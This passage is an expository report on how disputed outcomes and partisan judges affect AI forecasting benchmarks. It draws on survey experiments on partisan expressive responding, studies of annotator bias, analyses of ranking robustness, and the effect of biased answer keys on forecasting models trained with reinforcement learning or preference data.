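Suppose an incumbent has a 50% chance of winning an election. If he wins, the opposition will probably accept the result, and the question has a 90% chance of being graded. If he loses, he will probably dispute the result, and the chance falls to 20%. The forecast of an incumbent win with the best expected score is then 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Annulling disputed elections would therefore reward forecasters for overrating incumbents who would refuse to concede, a distortion much like the one a one-sided veto causes under bridging.

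Removing questions before anyone makes a forecast avoids this incentive, but the evaluator then has to guess which outcomes people will dispute. The best model in Wen and colleagues' study did only slightly better than chance at this.

Either way, the test loses the questions on which a political lean would be easiest to see. Suppose two models have the same Brier score of 0.10 on 180 clear questions. On 20 contested ones, the first always answers 50%, while the second gives 90% to whichever answer the Red party would welcome. Once the evaluator drops the 20, the models' scores are identical. At Metaculus's annulment rate of about 8%, a test of 200 questions would lose 16, and the average score would not show whether all of them concerned elections.

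The forecasts on the 20 questions are informative even without agreed answers. If the answers that favour Red are true half the time, the second model's average score on these questions is 0.41, which is worse than the first model's 0.25. The second model scores better only if those answers are true more than 70% of the time. Readers need to see the forecasts to judge whether that is plausible.

An evaluator who removes questions should therefore publish each one in full, with every model's forecast and the score it would earn under each possible answer. The evaluator should also count the removed questions by party, using the same advance labels that would help check an AI judge for partisan lean. If 18 of 20 removed questions had official answers that embarrassed the same party, readers would have good reason to ask whether complaints from that party had influenced the removals.

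The record should state why each question was removed, who made the decision, and when. The date matters because an evaluator who removes a question after seeing the forecasts can change a model's score while appearing only to tidy up the test. Outcomes that an official body announced and a political camp rejected need a category separate from Metaculus's "ambiguous" and "annulled".

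## Whether people who dispute a fact really disagree

An evaluator who records what each political camp believes, or annuls a question because the camps disagree, assumes that people say what they believe. Suppose 90% of Venezuelan opposition supporters and 30% of government supporters say that González won the 2024 election. Some of the government supporters who name Maduro may never have seen the tally sheets. Some may privately think that González won but want to support their side. Others may have taken the question to be about who legally became president. The rest may know the evidence and sincerely believe that the opposition forged it.

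Each reason calls for different treatment. If people are mistaken, the evaluator can show them better evidence or rely on better-informed judges. People who are cheering for their side may answer honestly if they have a reason to. If people misunderstood the question, the evaluator can make it clearer. If they still disagree after all this, the evaluator has to withhold a verdict (as bridging does), report each camp's beliefs separately, or decide that one camp is wrong.

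### Paying people for correct answers

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, mostly under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Many political scientists took such gaps as evidence that partisans cannot agree even on facts. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether many partisans instead knew the answer less flattering to their party, or could have worked it out.

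The experiments took place in two nationally representative surveys, of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, both while George W. Bush was president. In each survey, respondents answered five questions about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. A randomly chosen group earned money for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008, another group got no money but read an appeal saying it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. A time limit discouraged people from looking up the answers.

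The researchers sorted wrong answers by whether they favored the respondent's party. A Republican who underestimated unemployment under Bush made a favorable error, and so did a Democrat who overestimated it. The researchers measured partisan bias by how far favorable errors outnumbered unfavorable ones.

| Survey and group | Flattering errors | Unflattering errors | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|
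| Both years, no incentive | 39.6% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
| Both years, paid | 34.8% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |
| 2008, no incentive | 38.3% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| 2008, paid | 34.1% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |
| 2008, appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |

Payment removed almost half of the bias overall, and in 2008 the appeal worked about as well as payment. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the margin of error around the overall 5.4-point fall runs from almost nothing to almost the whole bias.

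A second team found a similar effect with different questions and samples, which makes it more likely that the fall is real. Prior and colleagues report that the experiments in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. That figure is not directly comparable with the 5.4 points, because Bullock and colleagues left out questions on which the parties had not differed to begin with. One of their experiments also paid people for admitting they did not know, and the gap shrank further, so some of the partisan answers must have been guesses.

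Payment could reduce bias by persuading people to stop giving answers they know are false, or by making them think harder. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might assume it is high because a Republican is president, then reconsider when a dollar is at stake. Her first answer would be sincere but would contain no information about unemployment. Prior and colleagues found that incentives reduced bias among people who knew more about politics and made no difference among those who knew little. This suggests that the better-informed respondents had been holding back things they knew, or at least knew enough to improve on a partisan guess.

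An evaluator can use the appeal for accuracy from these experiments, since it costs nothing and does not require anyone to know the right answer. When Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in the questions, bias appeared to rise and the incentives appeared to lose about half their effect, although both changes could be due to chance. Someone asking a panel about a disputed election might do better to leave out politicians' names wherever the question makes sense without them.

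### Bets on the 2020 election

Paying for correct answers requires an answer key, which is easy to provide for the unemployment rate. On a contested outcome, the evaluator again has to decide which answer is correct. A Republican who thinks fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, but expects the researchers to disagree, can earn the money by giving the researchers' answer. Like the forecasters who study the electoral council, this respondent would be predicting the judge's decision. Payment would then shrink the gap between the parties' answers without revealing what anyone believes.

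Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem by letting people bet on events. In late November 2020, Trump and his allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would overturn the election result in court, and in the summer of 2021 that it would return him to office. Everyone would be able to see whether Trump was president on the date in question, whatever they thought about the vote count. The bets suggested that about 80% of the Republicans who made the first prediction were sincere, and more than 90% of those who made the second.

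The researchers also used three methods that do not involve money. They asked some people to ignore their personal feelings and answer honestly. They gave others a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to admit to a particular belief. Some of the lists included the fraud claim, which let the researchers estimate how many people believed it. Finally, they let people express related opinions, on the theory that respondents sometimes answer the question they wish they had been asked. For instance, a diner who hated the service might rate the food badly if the survey asks only about the food.

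None of these methods produced statistically significant evidence of insincerity. On a scale from 0 (Biden would definitely have won anyway) to 1 (he definitely won because of fraud), Republicans averaged 0.404 without any prompt. A request for honesty lowered the average by 0.005, and a stronger request raised it by 0.019.

The bets are better evidence of sincerity than of insincerity. Someone who bets money on Trump's return probably believes he will return, but someone certain there was fraud could still bet against him because they expected the courts to ignore it. The respondents came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they were not a representative sample, although experiments there tend to give results close to those in the wider population.

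People who sincerely endorse a claim can still be unsure of it. About half of those who endorsed the fraud claim accepted it confidently, while the others found it plausible and were giving their best guess. This distinction matters for grading because new evidence is more likely to persuade someone who is guessing. The confident beliefs were stable over time, which Graham and Yair note is unusual for political misperceptions.

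### How much of a partisan gap is insincere

The early experiments with payment found larger effects than is typical. Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, reanalysed 44 American studies that tried to reduce insincere or careless partisan answers. On average, Democrats and Republicans started 19% of the response scale apart, and the treatments cut this by roughly a quarter, to about 14%. Payment removed about a third of the gap. Requests for honesty or accuracy reduced it by only about two points, so they are probably less effective than they looked in 2008.

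Cheering varies a lot around these averages. In one study, researchers showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15% of Republicans picked Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. The photographs are unlikely to have fooled that many more Republicans than Democrats, so most of the difference was presumably cheering. Studies of COVID-19 found hardly any cheering. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a survey by shrinking every partisan gap by a quarter, because that would leave too much cheering in some answers and remove real belief from others.

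Several more recent experiments found little or no insincerity. One took place in April and May 2025, after Trump's return to office, when Republicans had become much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Graham asked over 2,800 Americans to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet released. Some could earn $2 for a correct answer. The incentive made them try harder, since they took longer and looked up more information, but the partisan gap was 0.38 standard deviations with the money and 0.44 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

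A 2025 study by Erik Nisbet, Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond used invented rumours instead of money. According to CCPP, a research centre at Northwestern University, the researchers wrote pairs of plausible falsehoods, one critical of Democrats and one of Republicans, and put them in eight rounds of a survey during and after the 2020 election. If people were cheering, meaning they claimed to believe things just to hurt the other party, they should have endorsed rumours about their opponents much more often than rumours about their own side. They endorsed both kinds at similar rates. This is good evidence that people don't cheer about obscure claims, but they may cheer more when party leaders have told them which answer helps their side, and no one had done that for these newly invented rumours.

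People who consult different sources may still disagree even when they try harder to answer correctly. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (Peterson and Iyengar, 2021), respondents could search for information before answering. Insincere answers given to support a party inflated the partisan gaps only modestly, and paying for correct answers did not reduce the differences in which information each side chose. An evaluator who wants both camps to consider the same evidence about a contested outcome therefore has to show it to them.

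### Annotators' politics and background

A similar question arises about the people who label data for AI systems. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked politically diverse participants to rate how toxic online posts were. Participants who were more conservative, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic. People with different ideas about race can read the same post closely and react differently, so the participants who disagreed were not necessarily careless or insincere.

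People's backgrounds can also affect whether they judge a chatbot's reply to be safe. The DICES dataset, released in 2023, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by large and diverse groups of people, along with details such as the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. Each conversation has enough ratings for researchers to check whether one group consistently sees a danger that others do not, which is impossible with the usual three or five annotators. But the dataset does not record raters' party, so researchers cannot use it to check whether safety ratings divide along political lines.

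Party seems to matter less when people rate whether statements are true. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano 2023, revised 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports that thousands of truthfulness ratings from non-experts often agreed with those of expert fact-checkers. Soprano also examined the raters' political background, but the thesis's summary names timing and experience, not party, as the main influences on quality. Graham's reanalysis supports this. Although researchers had chosen its 242 questions because they suspected partisan bias, the average answers of Democrats and Republicans had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

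The difference arises partly because a rater can look up a fact. Two people who disagree about the unemployment rate can open the same government table, but no table shows how offensive a joke is. An offensiveness label is also partly meant to record the rater's own reaction.

Researchers can also miss a party effect because of how they look for it. Suppose raters of both parties score their own politicians' statements 10 points too high for truthfulness and the other party's 10 points too low. If a test has equal numbers of statements from each party, Democratic and Republican raters will have the same average score and the same average error. A researcher who compares only those averages will find no effect of party, even though every rating favors the rater's own party. Comparing how each group rates each party's statements would reveal the effect.

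Contested outcomes fall between these cases. They have a factual answer, as the unemployment rate does, but the camps do not trust the same source for it. Finding no party effect on ratings of ordinary factual statements is therefore weak evidence that party won't affect ratings of a disputed election.

Some labels that look factual also depend on how people use words. In *Misleading through Inconsistency* (Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber, 2025), politically diverse annotators judged whether pairs of political statements were consistent. One pair combined the view that the family deserves special protection with the view that parents should pay for their children's daycare. These don't contradict each other, but many people would expect someone who holds the first view to reject the second. Agreement among annotators was 0.528 on a kappa-like scale, and about 16% of the pairs ended in a tie,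 which the researchers broke at random. The researchers expected annotators' politics to affect their judgements, but the agreement score alone doesn't show whether this happened, because annotators would also disagree if they understood "inconsistent" differently.

### A test for one contested question

The evidence suggests that incentives and instructions will usually remove a modest part of a political split, and sometimes none of it. Showing people evidence can remove some more, since corrections reduced belief in false claims in the studies of Community Notes and partisan fact-checkers. But an evaluator can't tell in advance how much a particular split will shrink, so an experiment may be worth running for an important question.

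For the Venezuelan election, the evaluator could recruit people from both camps and randomly divide each camp into four groups. The first group answers the original question, "Who won the 2024 presidential election?" The second answers a clearer one: "Which candidate received more votes, whatever the electoral council declared?" The third gets the clearer question with an appeal for accuracy. The fourth gets both of these and a file of evidence, half of it chosen by each camp. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

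| What the group receives | Opposition supporters naming González | Government supporters naming González | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Clearer question | 92% | 40% | 52 points |
| Clearer question and appeal | 92% | 45% | 47 points |
| Clearer question, appeal and evidence | 95% | 60% | 35 points |

Here, the wording accounts for 8 points of the original gap, cheering or careless guessing for 5, and missing evidence for 12. The other 35 points are disagreement that none of these remedies removed. Using separate groups matters because people who had already answered might stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

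Part of the remaining gap could still be cheering that the appeal was too weak to stop. Bets can help check this if the two accounts of the election predict different events. In early August 2024, for example, the evaluator could have offered bets on whether the electoral council would publish full results by 12 August. People who believed the council had counted a real Maduro victory had some reason to expect publication, so those who said he won and bet on publication were probably sincere. Those who said he won but bet against publication could also have been sincere, since they might have believed a cyberattack had destroyed the data.

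The evaluator could also ask the fourth group how sure they are and repeat the question a month later. People who are unsure or change their answers were probably guessing, and more evidence might still persuade them. Those who give the same confident answer twice, after reading the other side's best documents, have a settled belief.

The evaluator can then choose a remedy for each part. If most of the gap disappears with the clearer question, the evaluator only needs to rewrite the question. If the evidence closes most of the gap, a panel that has read the file can decide. If most of the gap remains, the evaluator should expect one camp to reject any verdict and should record the camps' beliefs separately from the outcome. The test can't show who is right. The evidence in this example moves government supporters much further than opposition supporters, but a one-sided file could do the same,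 so each camp should choose half of the evidence.

Few evaluators could afford to run such a test on more than a handful of questions, because it needs so many people. With 300 people from each camp in every group, chance alone could make two gaps differ by about nine points, enough to explain both the 8-point and the 5-point falls. Reducing this to five points would take about 1,000 people per camp in every group, or 8,000 in all. Even then, the test would miss a real five-point fall about half the time.

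The results may also understate how much the judges who fill in an answer key cheer, because one member of a small bridging panel can block a result that embarrasses their party, while one survey respondent who bluffs barely changes a percentage. An evaluator could check for this by giving the same question and evidence to other people from the same camps and telling them, truthfully, that their answers will not affect any score. If the judges divide much more sharply than these people do, some judges may be voting for their side.

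## How far the choice of judge changes which model wins

People who use a test to choose between models mostly care about the order of the scores. A judge who favors one party will put some wrong answers in the answer key, but if every reasonable judge would rank the models the same way, these people can ignore the dispute over judges. An evaluator can check this with arithmetic, since only the questions that judges answer differently can change the ranking.

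### Reversing one outcome

When a recorded yes becomes a no, the Brier score of a forecast *p* changes from (1 − *p*)² to *p*², a difference of

$$p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1.$$

Changing an outcome from yes to no worsens the score by 0.8 for a forecaster who gave yes a probability of 0.9, by 0.2 for one who said 0.6, and not at all for one who said 0.5. Changing it from no to yes improves their scores by the same amounts.

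Suppose model A assigned a probability of *p*ₐ to a yes and model B assigned *p*ᵦ. In a test of *N* questions, changing one ruling from yes to no moves the gap between their average scores by 2(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)/*N* in B's favour. If both models had assigned 0.95, both would score badly on that question, but the gap between them would not change.

In the FutureSearch test, Bosse and colleagues scored forecasting models as well as AI judges on 1,499 questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 0.134, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came second with 0.149. Suppose that on some questions recorded as yes, Gemini's forecast was 0.9 and GPT-5's was 0.6. Changing one of those outcomes to no would cut Gemini's lead by 0.6/1,499, or 0.0004, so 38 such changes (2.5% of the questions) would put GPT-5 ahead. GPT-5 led the smaller GPT-5 Mini by only 0.006, which 15 such changes would erase. On FutureSearch's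 2026 leaderboard, the models in eighth and ninth place both scored 0.149, so one reversed outcome could decide their order.

Gemini's first place looks fairly safe. The expert's sample of 100 contained two reversed answers, which suggests about 30 in the whole set. When the three Gemini judges disagreed, the Claude judge overruled their majority about a quarter of the time, on roughly 34 questions. Using the majority's answers instead would not quite close the gap, even if every change counted against Gemini and the two models' forecasts were 30 points apart each time.

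Bosse and colleagues report that Gemini came first in all 10,000 of their bootstrap samples. Each sample is a new set of questions drawn at random from the original test, allowing repeats, and the models are ranked again on each set. This shows how much the ranking depends on which questions were selected. But every sample uses the same recorded answers, so the result is not evidence that Gemini would also have won under a different judge.

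The judge is a particular concern here because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, the model that won. If Gemini tends to misread a certain kind of news story, it could make the same mistake as forecaster and judge, which would raise its score. The Gemini forecasts relied on research that GPT-5 had gathered in October, while the judges searched for the answers in January, which reduces this risk. An evaluator could check whether Gemini favored the wrong answers more strongly than GPT-5 did, but two reversed answers are too few for that test.

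### When reversals cancel out

Thirty reversals that each moved the gap by 0.0004 would change it by 0.012 if they all favoured the same model. If each was equally likely to favour either model, they would typically change it by about 0.002, because most would cancel out.

Random errors do have a small effect on average. Suppose a judge reverses each correct answer with probability *e*, and A's lead over B under the correct answers is *L*. Let *h*ₐ and *h*ᵦ be the averages of *p*(1 − *p*) for each model's forecasts, which are higher for a model that stays close to 50%. A's expected lead is then

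$$(1-2e)L + 2e(h_A - h_B).$$

The first term shrinks the lead, and the second penalizes the bolder model. With *e* = 0.02, *L* = 0.015, *h*ₐ = 0.10 and *h*ᵦ = 0.15, the expected lead falls to 0.0124. An evaluator who uses a careless but impartial judge will therefore usually still identify the better model, unless the models are very close in performance.

A judge's errors in favor of one side add up to an advantage for one model only if the models consistently differ in the chances they give that side. If an electoral council always declares the incumbent the winner, the ranking barely changes when all the models give incumbents similar chances. But if one model consistently gives incumbents higher chances than the others do, every false declaration helps it.

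Many robustness checks miss systematic bias in the judges. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in different countries, researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which they randomly reversed some of the judges' labels. The rankings stayed close to the original, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out systematic bias. To test for that, the researchers would have needed to reverse labels together, such as all the borderline ones in one country.

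### What happens when researchers replace the judges

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared a ranking of six models based on crowdworkers' preferences with one based on subject experts' preferences. For each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers from these models, two crowdworkers and two experts had chosen the answer they preferred. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups preferred opposite answers in 9.2% of these pairs, but their preferences produced the same ranking of the six models.

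The reversals mostly cancelled out. Changing the judges moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and most of the models were further apart than that. Luck also helped keep the ranking the same, since two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of trading places. Jha then estimated what would happen if more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates. The last column below applies the same assumptions to the top two models.

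| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place | Chance that the second model overtakes the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% | 6% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% | 20% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% | 34% |

With 20 models, a new group of judges will almost certainly change the ranking somewhere, but the leader will more likely than not stay ahead of the runner-up. These estimates assume that changing the judges affects each model independently. Models on real leaderboards tend to have similar scores, which would make swaps more likely.

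Replacing experts with an AI judge may be similar to replacing them with crowdworkers. All three AI judges Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 points.

Correcting an answer key can also change the scores a lot and the ranking only a little. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in a difficult image-recognition test. When additional correct labels were accepted, the accuracy of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. The rankings before and after correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, which means that about one pair of models in 20 swapped order. But the corrections did reverse one of the test's conclusions. A group of 22 models had seemed 3.7 points less robust to difficult images than expected, and after the corrections it seemed 2.1 points more robust than expected.

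When an answer key contains many errors, a small lead is weak evidence that one system is better than another. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the answers are wrong in one part of BIRD, a test of how well systems turn ordinary questions into database queries. It calculates that a system must lead another by about five points on that part before an evaluator can be 95% confident that the leading system is better.

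These results are reassuring for large tests with clear leaders. They are weaker evidence about political forecasts, because no party benefited from the mislabelled images, and a model's political lean would not have made it more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Tetlock's rescoring of political experts

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock examined how disputes over outcomes affect a ranking of forecasters. He had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments*, a later article he co-wrote. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, did better than hedgehogs, who explained events through one big idea. Many experts protested that their failed forecasts should not count against them, so Tetlock rescored the forecasts to test whether accepting such protests would erase the foxes' lead.

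Some experts disputed whether events had really proved them wrong. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that hedgehogs and foxes raised such disputes about equally often, so allowing for them did not help the hedgehogs catch up. Equal numbers of disputes alone would not guarantee this result, because hedgehogs made bolder forecasts. By the formula above, reversing an outcome improves the score of a wrong 95% forecast by 0.9 but that of a wrong 70% forecast by only 0.4. The foxes' lead was presumably large enough to outweigh this difference.

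Others said that the event had almost happened. An evaluator can give partial credit for a near miss by recording the outcome as, say, 0.3 instead of 0. The penalty for a hedgehog who had said 0.9 would fall from 0.81 to 0.36, and the penalty for a fox who had said 0.6 would fall from 0.36 to 0.09. The hedgehog gains more from the same adjustment, and hedgehogs also had more misses to excuse. According to LeCompte, partial credit narrowed the gap, but only implausibly large amounts closed it.

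A third defence was that the expert had made "the right mistake". Someone who wrongly predicts a war might argue that a false alarm is better than failing to warn of a real one. An evaluator who agrees can penalize false alarms less than missed wars. Dan Gardner and Tetlock wrote in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that it is a value judgement whether a bold forecaster's occasional hits justify many false alarms. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the hedgehogs still trailed after every attempt to adjust the scores for near misses and right mistakes. LeCompte adds that no reasonable bonus for correct extreme forecasts closed the gap.

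The experts often described their own failures as near misses, but as Collins notes, almost none of them extended the same excuse to rivals. An evaluator who gave credit only to forecasters who asked for it would reward complaining. Any adjustment has to apply to everyone who made a similar forecast on the same question, including those who never objected.

Tetlock's result is encouraging because the foxes stayed ahead under several ideas of what counts as being right. But he compared large groups, and the hedgehogs held many ideologies, so an outcome recorded in the left's favour would have helped some of them and hurt others. Those effects would not offset each other when comparing two AI models with opposite political leans or ranking individual experts.

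### Rankings that change with the measure

Evaluators who agree on the answers can still disagree about how to score them. After the LeWiDi-2025 competition on predicting annotators' labels, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) compared five versions of a model in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*. The versions differed only in the information they were given about each annotator. One used only an identifying code, another used a "passport" of personal details, and a third used a "composite" summary of the texts to which the annotator had given each label. The other two combined the composite with the code or the passport.

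The table shows the results for sarcasm ratings, using the competition's error measure (lower is better) and F1 and ROC-AUC (higher is better for both). ROC-AUC measures how well a model separates the labels.

| Information about the annotator | Error, researchers' own evaluation | F1 | ROC-AUC | Error, competition's test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 22.8% | 23.1 | **67.2** | **24.1%** |
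| Passport | 23.2% | 23.4 | 66.4 | 24.7% |
| Composite | 22.9% | 23.2 | 64.9 | 24.9% |
| Composite and code | 22.7% | **23.8** | 65.2 | 24.8% |
| Composite and passport | **22.6%** | 23.4 | 65.4 | 24.6% |

In Sarumi and colleagues' own evaluation, a different model wins on each of the three measures, and they conclude that the best model depends heavily on the measure. That is probably true in general, since measures reward different things, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The lowest and highest errors in the first column are only 0.6 points apart, and a different model wins on that same measure when it is applied to the competition's data.

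The irony results are even less stable. The version with the composite and passport had the lowest error in the researchers' own evaluation (31.8%) but the highest error on the competition's data (35.3%). When the order changes this much between datasets, an evaluator should treat the models as roughly tied before asking which measure is right.

### Reporting scores under several answer keys

An evaluator who cannot settle the contested questions can publish each model's score under every plausible answer key. In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, ten concern disputed elections in which the authorities declared the incumbent the winner but independent evidence favours the challenger. Model A gave each incumbent a 90% chance of winning, Model B 40% and Model C 50%. Their average scores on the other 190 questions were 0.120, 0.115 and 0.140.

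| Model | Official results | Independent evidence | Contested questions left out | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.115 (1st) | 0.155 (3rd) | 0.120 (2nd) | 1–3 |
| B | 0.127 (2nd) | 0.117 (1st) | 0.115 (1st) | 1–2 |
| C | 0.146 (3rd) | 0.146 (2nd) | 0.140 (3rd) | 2–3 |

Only 5% of the questions are contested, but the choice of judge for those questions determines which model wins. Model A is the better choice for someone who needs to know what electoral authorities will announce, and model B is better for someone who wants to know how people will vote, so a single published ranking would mislead one of them.

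The share of contested questions also limits how far the choice of judge can move the gap between two models' average scores. In a test of *N* questions, reversing one outcome changes the gap by at most 2/*N*, so the gap can move by at most twice the contested share. The maximum occurs when one model predicted 0 and the other predicted 1. About 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts go to a vote. In a test with the same share of contested questions, no choice of judge could move the gap by more than about 0.004. In a test made up of disputed elections, the limit is too high to be useful.

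A more precise check uses the actual forecasts. For each contested question, the evaluator picks the answer that the runner-up gave a higher probability than the leader did. If the leader still has the better score, no set of answers to those questions would put the runner-up ahead. If not, the evaluator has to ask whether any real judge would give that combination of answers. It might favour incumbents in some countries and challengers in others only because that hurts the leader.

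The range of ranks should also allow for luck in the choice of questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses bootstrap samples to report such ranges for SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. The top two models each ranged from 1st to 6th and the third-place model from 1st to 7th, although the samples all used the same recorded results. An evaluator of political forecasts could repeat the bootstrap under each answer key and publish the combined range. Within each key, answers that depend on the same judge should change together, because reversing them independently would let many of the changes cancel out and make the ranking look more secure than it is.

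When an evaluator publishes several answer keys, a developer whose model did badly can usually find one under which it wins, and so make the kind of selective excuse that Tetlock encountered. The evaluator can guard against this by choosing the keys before seeing any forecasts and naming the judge or rule behind each one, such as "the electoral authority's declaration" or "the published tally sheets".

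## What a contested answer key teaches a model

An evaluator can publish a model's scores under several answer keys and let readers choose between them. A developer who trains a model usually has to pick one key, and that choice affects everyone who uses the model. A biased key used only for testing produces misleading scores, but training on it changes the model's answers, perhaps even to questions the key never covered.

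### From a recorded outcome to a reward

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to forecast by comparing its own attempts. The model made four forecasts for each question. A program scored each forecast against the recorded outcome and subtracted the average of the four scores. It then adjusted the model to make the above-average forecasts more likely.

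Suppose the model's four forecasts of a Maduro victory are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the answer key lists Maduro as the winner, the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.365 above the average, and training makes the model more likely to give that forecast. If the key lists González, the same forecast scores 0.435 below the average, and training makes the model less likely to give it.

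The adjustment also applies to the reasoning the model wrote before each forecast. The low forecasts might have relied on opinion polls and the high ones on the government's control of the electoral council. An answer key that lists Maduro as the winner would then teach the model to reason from control of the council, which works well for predicting what the council will declare but poorly for predicting how people will vote.

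Developers have taken their verdicts from several kinds of judge.

| Work | Training questions | Whose verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | 10,000 from Polymarket, plus 100,000 generated ones in a second experiment | Polymarket; an automated system for the generated questions |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Polymarket |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | about 52,000 generated from news articles | five news outlets, as read by language models |
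| Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 generated from news articles | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading later news |

The five outlets were Forbes, CNN, Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. Each answer had to appear word for word in an article. An AI filter rejected 60% of the roughly 745,000 candidate questions, most often because the article did not clearly establish the answer.

Turtel and colleagues describe the conclusion of an election as publicly observable and verifiable. They argue that errors by their judge, Gemini, only add noise because it has no access to the forecasts. This separation stops the forecaster from influencing the judge, but the errors can still be systematic. If Gemini's verdicts tended to follow electoral authorities, the forecaster could learn that pattern from the verdicts alone. Still, training lowered the forecaster's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179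 on 293 Metaculus questions that Gemini did not resolve, so it had learned more than the patterns in Gemini's verdicts.

Another option is to reward a model for matching a market's price instead of the final outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* reports better learning with prices from high-volume markets, since a single outcome is partly luck. But traders in a contested market are partly forecasting how the judge will rule, so the judge's bias would reach the model through the price.

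### From human preferences to a reward

Chatbots also learn from people's opinions of their answers. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula for the link between scores and choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}},$$

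where *r* is the score of each answer. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer that names González as the winner to one that names Maduro, the formula fits their choices when the first answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution to this problem, the training multiplies the odds of giving answer A instead of B by

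$$e^{\beta(r_A-r_B)},$$

where *β* is larger when the developer gives the score more weight. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to name either man. With *β* = 1, it would name González 60% of the time, matching the annotators. With *β* = 5, it would name him 88% of the time. If the developer had instead hired a pool in which 40% preferred the González answer, the same training would bring the figure down to 12%. A modest difference between two pools of annotators can therefore become a large difference between two chatbots.

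### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose a judge reverses each answer at random with probability *e*. By the earlier formula for predicting a judge, a forecaster who believes *p* does best by reporting *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, which is 0.86 when *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05. Training on this judge's answers moves every forecast towards 50% but keeps the forecasts in the same order, and a developer who knows *e* can convert 0.86 back into 0.9.

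One-sided errors have a different effect. The table compares the random judge with one who records 10% of incumbents' defeats as victories and makes no other mistakes. If incumbents win half of all elections, both judges make about five mistakes per 100 elections.

| Actual chance that the incumbent wins | Best report, random errors | Best report, one-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 19% |
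| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 86% | 91% |

The one-sided judge teaches the model to overrate every incumbent. These shifts are small because the table spreads the errors evenly, but real errors are likely to cluster. If all five errors came from countries where the government controls the count, a capable model could learn to forecast official victories there and stay accurate elsewhere.

Researchers have mostly studied label errors in subjects such as mathematics, where a program rewards a model for matching the listed answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that corrupting up to 30% of labels had little effect on performance in most settings. Some combinations of model and subject tolerated 70%, while others deteriorated at 50%. Results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggest that noisy rewards mainly slow learning if they remain informative.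 *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disagrees, arguing that earlier results looked reassuring partly because the data treated as wrong contained some correct answers.

Even the optimistic results carry over poorly to forecasting. If 30% of the answers in a mathematics answer key are wrong at random, the correct answer to a problem usually still earns more reward than any other answer, so the best policy is unchanged. But a Brier reward depends on exact frequencies, so the same error rate would lower the forecast that earns the most expected reward from 0.9 to 0.66.

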